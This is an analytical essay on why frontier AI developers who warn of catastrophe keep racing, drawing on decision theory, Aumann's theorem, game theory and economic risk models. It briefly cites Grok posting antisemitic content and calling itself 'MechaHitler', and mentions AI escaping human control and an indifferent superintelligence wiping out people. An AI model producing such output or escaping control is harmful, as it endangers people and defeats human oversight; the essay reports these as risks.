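# AI developers who agree that AI is dangerous yet keep racing, and what this suggests about superintelligent agents

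## Agreeing about the danger without agreeing about what to do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI and Anthropic are both frontier developers, and they compete for customers and staff. The leaders of both have warned in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, but both companies keep building more capable AI. Their conduct is a useful case for decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), because they are rivals who profess the same fear and each could act on it.

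Two essays published on 30 November 2026 show the pattern. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of AI agents like the one behind a recent cyberattack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. By November he wanted development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he called stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not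 get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Developers can believe AI is dangerous and keep racing to build it without contradicting themselves, just as people have operations and climb mountains believing it might kill them. Their behavior bears on the more general claim that agents who share all their empirical beliefs may still fail to hold back from a danger if their motives differ. Empirical beliefs are about how things are or will be, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how fast a rival is moving, rather than about what is worth having.

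The claim matters because some people hope that superintelligent agents would avoid an all-out contest. These agents are AI systems that pursue goals and greatly exceed human ability in nearly every domain, so they would presumably see the dangers of such a contest at least as well as people do. More intelligence should therefore bring more restraint if shared beliefs about the danger are enough to produce it. Otherwise, there would need to be some other reason for the hope.

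### Why a probability does not settle a decision

Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of choice under uncertainty. To apply it, an agent needs a probability and a utility for each possible outcome of each act. The utility is a number for how good or bad the outcome would be by the agent's own standards. The agent multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results for each act, and picks the act with the highest total.

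Suppose, to use invented figures, that two developers each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent if they stay out of the race, since others will carry on anyway, and at 12 per cent if they join it. Both would lose the same amount, L, in a catastrophe. They differ only in G, the amount each would gain from taking part if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worth 0.88G − 0.12L and staying out is worth −0.10L, so joining is better whenever G is more than one forty-fourth of L. A developer whose gain would be a twentieth of the loss therefore joins, one whose gain would be a hundredth of it stays out, and neither has made a mistake.

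They differ in their stakes, meaning what each stands to gain or lose, by its own values, in each possible outcome. Decision theorists mostly do not ask whether G ought to be so large. The minimal account of rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* covers how an agent's beliefs and desires should fit together, but not which desires are appropriate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. None of them supports the idea that shared beliefs lead to shared choices. Aversion to risk further weakens that idea, since two agents with the same probabilities and utilities could still choose differently if they gave different weight to the worst case.

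David Hume gave the best-known philosophical version of the split between belief and desire in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he wrote, "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." In his view, reason can inform us about the world and find the means to an end, but the desire for that end has to come from somewhere else.

Learning a fact can end a desire for something you wanted only as a means to something else. Oxford University Press' blog post *What might superintelligences value?* describes the Humean view that learning more may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. A reader rightly objected in the comments that if you want a glass of gin and learn that it's gasoline, you stop wanting to drink what is in the glass. But you wanted that particular glass only as a means to having a drink, and you still want the drink.

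The same distinction applies to the motives of AI developers. A company's leaders may want to be first only because they believe their rivals are careless, and they would lose that desire if they stopped believing this. Amodei's commitment to stop if he no longer thought safe AI was possible also depends on a belief. But leaders who want the prize for its own sake may still want it whatever they learn about how careful their rivals are.

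Followers of Immanuel Kant would go further. According to the blog post, they think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. (The same reader disputed this account too, because Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone to a particular end.) If these Kantians are right, the claim that agents can share beliefs but have different motives would fail for fully rational agents, because enough knowledge would give them the same aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) took a view much closer to Hume's, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

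### What Aumann proved about beliefs

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) shows that if two rational people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give the event afterwards. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

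To prove this, let P be the narrowest event that contains the true state of the world and is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's possible states of information divide P into separate parts. She must give the event in question the same probability, q₁, in every part, because otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. The event's probability given P is therefore also q₁. The second person's information divides P differently, but the same reasoning shows that the event's probability given P is q₂. Because they started from the same prior, the event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

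Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people begin by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one third. Once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until their figures match.

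The conditions for agreement are demanding, because two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann constructed a case with four equally likely states in which one person's probability is a half and the other's is a third. Each knows the other's number, but they go on differing because the second cannot be sure that the first knows hers. He noted that telling each other the figures makes them common knowledge if the two people trust each other. Trust is a problem for companies, because a rival's published warning might be sincere, or it might be marketing or a bid for rules that suit the rival. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

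The common prior is perhaps the weaker assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann allowed that his result might count as evidence against this, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He didn't consider the evidence conclusive, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. He also passed on the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard unpleasant information. Competing developers have ample reason to suspect one another of such bias.

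Even if all the conditions hold, nothing about preferences follows from Aumann's model. It consists of possible states of the world, a probability for each, and a description of what each person learns, with no utilities and no acts to choose between. The two people with the coin both end up at one half, but if one has bet on heads and the other on tails, they still want opposite results as much as they did before. The theorem establishes at most convergence of beliefs, where agents assign the same probabilities to the same events, so convergence of motivation, where agents rank outcomes for the world in the same order whoever brings them about, would have to come from something else.

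### Wanting the same thing in two different ways

Two agents can have "the same motive" in two senses. Two firms that each want to win a market would both describe their aim as "that we win", but "we" refers to a different firm each time, and only one of them can get what it wants. Two doctors who want a patient to recover want the same event, whichever of them brings it about. Similar aims of the first kind produce conflict, which gets sharper as the aims become more similar.

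Agents of the second kind that also share their beliefs only need to coordinate. They must decide who does what and make sure that no vital job goes undone because each expected the other to do it. They can still fail at this, especially if they cannot communicate, but neither has a reason to defeat the other or to break a plan that suits them both.

For coordination to be the only remaining problem, though, the leaders must rank risky prospects the same way, as well as certain outcomes. Two leaders might both put a world of safe and abundant AI first, the present world second and a catastrophe last. But one might accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe to reach the safe and abundant world, while the other would accept no more than one in a thousand. Since building advanced AI is a gamble, they could still disagree about whether to build it.

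The developers' statements leave it unclear whether they want to win for the world's benefit or their own. OpenAI favours an industry in which "many companies can succeed" over a race with a sole winner, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Amodei hopes to spread good practice by example and competition, which he calls a race to the top. He wrote that this works better for the leading company, but denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. If several leaders each wanted only what is best for the world, and each believed the world would be safest with his or her own company in front, they would compete about as hard as people who simply wanted to win. At most one of them could be right about who is safest, and if they came to agree on that, they would no longer have a reason to compete. The same agreement would not remove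 that reason for companies that wanted to win for their own benefit.

Game theory can describe the conflicts that remain. Racing here means raising capability as fast as one can, given what rivals do, and restraint means developing more slowly than one could, or not at all, to lower a risk. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice, and it can be one that every actor dislikes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a mutual race, though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria, and the actors can get stuck in the race even though both would be better off restrained.

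The two games differ in what a developer would prefer to do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead, and only enforcement that changed the rewards could hold it back, whereas in a trust dilemma it would stop too, so good evidence of its rivals' restraint would be enough. Outsiders cannot tell from public statements which preference a developer has, because both kinds of developer could sincerely call for shared rules. For example, OpenAI's wish for standards that don't put cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage fits either game.

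### Three explanations

One explanation is that the developers agree about the danger but have different stakes, and each values the possible outcomes in a way that makes racing look like the better bet. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is partly a reason of this kind, since it concerns who would hold the power. If this explanation is right, the case also applies fairly directly to superintelligent agents. Better reasoning would correct their beliefs but, if Hume was right, would not change their final aims, so very intelligent agents with opposed aims could end up in the same race.

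A second explanation is that each developer would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same, but it can't. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If this explanation is right, we can infer much less about superintelligent agents from the companies' conduct, because the problem would be that companies are bad at checking on one another and making binding commitments. Agents that could inspect each other's workings, or make promises they couldn't break, might avoid this problem even if their aims differed. The companies' behaviour can't show whether superintelligent agents would have these abilities.

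The remaining explanation is that the developers agree less than they seem to. They use the same alarming words but hold different beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, what would prevent it, and whether their own work makes it more likely. People who share a worry can differ this much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads Amodei as expecting that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slowdown and so, very likely, a deal with China, and he wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Much of their disagreement is about facts. If rival developers differ in the same way, their conduct can't be used to test the claim about shared beliefs, because they never shared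 the beliefs. Superintelligent agents with far better evidence might agree where people have not, but whether they would then hold back would still depend on what they wanted.

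## What companies and governments said and did up to June 2026

Like Altman and Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have said that AI could go disastrously wrong and have kept making it more capable. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

The table below pairs a warning from each of the four with a step that he or his company took afterwards. Altman's warning comes from a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which he wrote before he had an AI company. Musk gave his at an investment conference in Riyadh (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). Hassabis and Amodei gave theirs when interviewers asked for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Hassabis's answer is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, and Amodei's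 is in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

| Leader | Warning | Probability | A later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | February 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | None given | Co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 |
| Elon Musk | October 2024: AI is "a significant existential threat" | 10 to 20 per cent that it "goes bad", with no time span | Launched Grok 4 in July 2025 |
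| Demis Hassabis | July 2025: the risk is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" | Declined to give one | Google made large gains with its Gemini models by December 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025: AI could go "really, really badly" | 25 per cent, with no time span | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 |

### From warning to building

Altman argued in his post that a superhuman machine wouldn't need to be malicious to kill everyone. It could be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because bacteria get in the way of our plans, not because we wish them ill. He thought it might not be possible to survive such a machine. He also criticised people who agreed that it would be dangerous but assumed it was a very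 long way off, calling this "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. The founders already mentioned "human-level AI" in their launch announcement, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, so they knew of the danger before they started building. Musk provided most of the early money. He testified in 2026 that he had intended OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which he believed had all of the field's money, computing power and talent at the time, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

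Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that he and his future Anthropic co-founders had been among the first to recognise scaling laws, the regular way AI models improve with more computing power and training data. Musk also left OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI. People who already thought AI was dangerous founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and each new company gave the existing ones another rival.

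Musk founded xAI in the same year that he asked for a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk. The signatories warned that laboratories had an incentive to cut corners on safety to release products sooner. When the other laboratories didn't agree to pause, Musk joined them, announcing xAI that July, before the six months would have ended. He broke no promise by doing so, because he had asked for a general pause.

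Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They agreed that preventing AI from wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war, according to the text printed in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is the closest the three companies have come to publicly stating a shared belief, but the statement contains no probability, date or instruction to developers. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it without having to slow down.

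By the time Musk gave his estimate in Riyadh, xAI had raised $6 billion that year and was reportedly in talks to raise more at a valuation of about $40 billion. In June 2025 he said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. The remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

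xAI demonstrated Grok 4 the following month, the day after Grok had attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on Musk's social network, X. Musk said at the event that AI would most likely be good for humanity. If it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

In the spring of 2026 Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit business went to trial. According to Roytburg (2026), he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". In *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, Ortutay (2026) quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, telling Musk's lawyers that "despite these risks" Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

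In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said no one should deploy them without being able to control them. It suggested that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems that can improve themselves. In the same post, OpenAI predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, and that systems would soon be able to do tasks that take a person days or weeks. It wanted minimal extra regulation for models at around the existing level of capability.

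OpenAI had raised the possibility of slowing down as a decision for the whole field, but within a month it was trying to catch up with a single rival, Google. Google's progress with Gemini set off a "code red" at OpenAI, an urgent effort to improve ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

Hassabis has worried for years about how fast AI is being developed. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he said that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", as Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reported him saying in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. By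 December 2025, Google's progress was making OpenAI hurry.

His forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match or outdo people across a broad range of tasks, grew shorter. In December 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was saying it could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that nobody knows how fast AI will develop or how controllable it will be, and that the stakes are huge both ways. He thinks the only sensible approach under those conditions is "to proceed with cautious optimism", with perhaps ten times as much research into the risks. Such uncertainty could equally be a reason to wait. He seems to favor going ahead because he fears what would happen without AI. He said he would be really worried for humanity, given problems such as climate and disease,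 if nothing like AI were on the way.

Anthropic's warnings about AI and its advances in building it came closer together in time. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ten weeks later Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

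Anthropic announced Mythos without releasing it to the public, which was cautious. But a developer that withholds a finished model can still use what it learned to build the next one, so withholding a model is weaker evidence of restraint than declining to train it.

Not every developer shared the alarm. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the idea that AI threatened humanity ridiculous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not sign the extinction statement. In 2025 Meta set up a laboratory to build superintelligence. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this would raise new safety concerns, but he wrote mostly about what the technology would do for individuals. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel and colleagues note.

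Meta's chief scientist thought the danger absurd, while the heads of its rivals feared extinction, yet all of these companies set out to build the same thing. Fear may have changed how carefully some of them worked, but it doesn't seem to have determined whether they joined the race.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

News reports tend to list the leaders' figures together, though they may not refer to the same outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Musk's "as high as 20%" and Amodei's 25 per cent alongside the 10 to 20 per cent of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. Hinton was talking about human extinction, while Musk, at least in Riyadh, was talking about AI that "goes bad", which could mean many things.

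Amodei's figure is a little clearer, but it isn't an estimate of extinction either. He said he hated the term p(doom) and answered in his own words. In an earlier interview, quoted on the If Anyone Builds It website, he had given a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a world war or a permanent dictatorship that left most people alive. Amodei could therefore believe his 25 per cent figure and still think extinction much less likely than Hinton does. He also gave a 75 per cent chance that things go "really, really well". Together with the 25 per cent, that adds up to 100 and excludes any outcome in between, which suggests that he meant both numbers loosely.

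The estimates also cover different time spans, and some give none. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, was unusually specific in September 2026, when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Legg's range applies only if such AI arrives, whereas Hubinger's figure also depends on how soon it arrives.

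Two people can give a journalist the same probability of extinction from AI while disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is. In a hypothetical example, one person thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill everyone soon after it arrived. The other thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it arrives in that time and a 60 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. If the deaths also fall within the ten years and nothing else could cause them, both people put the chance of extinction within the decade at 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). They would probably disagree about what to do, since the second has much more reason than the first to oppose building human-level AI at all.

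Another difficulty is that "doom" is, as Axios describes it, a catch-all for dangers ranging from people using AI to make weapons to AI systems escaping human control. A leader who fears misuse may want to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, and may feel safest if his own company has the best one, while a leader who fears losing control of AI has less reason to feel safe with any company in front. The estimated risk also depends on which disasters are counted. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a race to superintelligence, and note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent.

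Several people at Google have declined to give a figure. Hassabis thinks a number would imply precision that nobody has. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". A Google DeepMind executive told Royle (2026) that August, in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero". Phrases like these could mean 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

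Imprecise estimates of the danger can still be alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the figures as guesses that are probably too low. They compare them with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure of 10 per cent is 10,000 times that. Even if he had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, the risk of a disaster that could kill everyone would still be 100 times what an engineer accepts for a bridge.

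The comparison is a good argument that society should not tolerate such a risk. It is less useful for deciding what a single company should do, because an engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge can usually be sure that it won't be built, while an AI developer who refuses to build a model knows that others will probably build something similar. What matters most for the developer's decision is its added risk, meaning how much its taking part changes the probability of catastrophe. Added risk can be negative if a careful company takes customers and staff from a careless one. Amodei could consistently believe that the chance of disaster is 25 per cent with Anthropic in the race and 27 per cent without it. Musk's remark that AI was happening whether or not he joined in suggests that he thought his own added risk was close to zero. We can't infer either man's view of his added risk from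 his published percentage, which is an estimate of the total risk.

### What governments have accepted

Governments have acknowledged the risk in general terms but have rarely estimated it. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, from the most capable AI models. They promised to work together to understand the risks, but none committed to slowing development.

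Governments also found it harder to agree on general statements. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which critics had already faulted for its lack of enforceable commitments, Axios reported. China signed. British officials said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech and said that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. Whether a government signed is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is, since governments refused for different reasons and signing required so little of them.

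In July 2025 the United States and China published AI plans within days of each other. The stated aim of the White House's plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, was global dominance in AI. The plan nevertheless acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and it proposed that the government test such systems for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan was more cooperative in tone and called for international work on safety and risk assessment, but it also promoted the rapid spread of AI through the economy. Neither plan gave a probability of catastrophe or named a level of risk at which the government would stop.

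Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether Washington and Beijing disagree about the danger or only about who should lead. Governments' reactions when they see a dangerous capability may be more informative. The Trump administration had shown little interest in general warnings, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 led it to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios, a role it had not played before.

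Ignorance of the danger can't explain why most of these companies kept racing. Altman described the danger before OpenAI was founded, and Musk called for a pause before he announced xAI. But up to June 2026, no developer on record had good reason to believe that all its serious rivals had stopped, and the slowdowns that began that summer were only partial. So we can't tell from the release of a new model whether the company wanted the prize, feared being left behind, or had leaders who privately thought the danger was small.

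## First explanation: the developers want different things

The developers may have kept building because they wanted what AI might bring. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can choose differently if they value the outcomes differently. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, and Dario Amodei seem to be an example. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström put the risk of AI wiping out humanity well into double-digit percentages and concluded that the leading companies were acting impermissibly. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is also in double digits, though it covers a broader kind of disaster, and his company continues to build AI.

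### The break-even probability

Imagine someone who alone decides whether a powerful AI gets built. Let p be the probability that building it ends in catastrophe, G the gain if it succeeds and L the loss if it doesn't. Both are measured against not building, which therefore counts as zero. The expected value of building is (1 − p)G − pL. This is above zero when G is greater than p(G + L), so the decision-maker should build if

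p < G / (G + L).

Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is 10 per cent and the value of success, G, is 1. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as success would be good has L = 5 and a threshold of 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. Building is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to him, so he builds. Someone with L = 20 has a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. Building is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 to her, so she stops.

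These two people disagree only when p is between 4.8 and 16.7 per cent. If new evidence lowered the risk to 3 per cent, both would build, and if it raised the risk to 20 per cent, both would stop. So even people with quite different values have a reason to get the probability right.

By the same formula, someone who accepts a 10 per cent risk must think the loss is less than nine times the gain, and someone who accepts 25 per cent must think it is less than three times the gain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2 per cent, which means he would build as long as the loss was less than 49 times the gain. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2 per cent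 chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

It seems odd that anyone could think the death of everybody was less than three times as bad as success would be good. But L is the difference between a catastrophe and what would have happened without AI, and without AI everyone now alive would still die eventually. Aaronson's reason for accepting as much as 2 per cent is that many other things threaten to wipe us out and AI might save us from them. The worse the future looks without AI, the higher the acceptable risk. (A rival who would build anyway changes the sum too.)

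### What riches and longer lives are worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, he did this after watching developers and investors such as Altman wrestle with AI's promise and its danger. His answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a parameter, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink faster, and well-being can't rise above a ceiling however much people consume.

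In his simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. Society should keep running the AI until the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Beyond that point, the expected loss of life outweighs the benefit of growth.

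When γ is 1, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten. By then people consume 55 times as much as at the start, and society has taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the ratio takes four and a half years to reach ten, consumption rises by 57 per cent, and the total risk is 4 per cent. The first society accepts about eight times as much risk as the second, although both have the same beliefs about AI.

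A change in beliefs can matter even more. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should stop when the ratio reaches five. The ratio is already six, so the best choice is not to run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

In his second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts the AI, instead of facing a risk every year. The highest acceptable risk is again G/(G + L), where L is the value of carrying on without AI and G is the improvement AI would bring. The table gives this threshold for different values of γ, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

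| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If everyone agreed that the risk was 10 per cent, a society with γ near 1 would adopt the AI for growth alone, but a society with γ at 2 would refuse it. Both would adopt it if it also halved the death rate. Longer life makes so much difference because extra consumption is worth little to people who already have plenty, while extra years may still be worth a great deal to them.

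Caring more about the future can raise or lower the threshold. When Jones gave future years more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the threshold fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI did not change life expectancy. If AI halved the death rate, the threshold rose from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. Two people who cared equally about future generations could therefore make opposite choices if they disagreed about how much AI would extend life.

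Jones's calculations treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel differently, and they would accept less risk. He also points out that the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for more consumption. Someone like Musk already has more money than he could spend, so if he rationally accepts a large risk of dying, he probably wants something other than personal enrichment.

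### Whether to launch now, later or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only what would be best for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. They stand to lose 40 years (L) and gain 1,360 (G), so the break-even risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the break-even risk would still be a third.

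These figures apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. Waiting is usually possible, and it gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Bostrom calculated the best delay for various combinations of risk, safety progress and values. The table below gives his results for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

| How people value future life | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
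|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | Never launch | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Later years count for less, but life after AI is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |

In the first column, people agree that there is a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying and that nobody can reduce it, but whether they launch at once or never launch depends on their values. Without discounting, the break-even formula gives a threshold of 97 per cent, so they launch at once. With a discount of 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth only about 33, so the threshold drops to about 44 per cent and they never launch. Doubling the quality of life after AI makes those 33 years worth 65, which raises the threshold to about 72 per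 cent, so they launch at once again.

Individuals would also prefer different launch dates for selfish reasons. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A developer's age and health could in principle affect his view of the right speed.

Bostrom's results don't support racing as much as the 97 per cent figure suggests. He thinks safety research would probably progress fastest once researchers had a finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios it is best to build quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

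In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected that Bostrom had left out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader said that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that concern for existing people's lifespans may be only one part of a "moral parliament", but it is still worth knowing which choice it would favour.

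That is a fair defence of the research, but it limits what we can infer about the companies. Jones and Bostrom show that differences in values are big enough, in principle, to explain why one person builds AI and another refuses, but neither measured what any developer values.

### What the developers say they want

Amodei writes about cures more than most developers do. He began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and joined the AI field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up that work. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei has survived a cancer that he says would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Someone with that history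 may worry more about the harm done by delay than someone who thinks of AI mainly as a way to write software.

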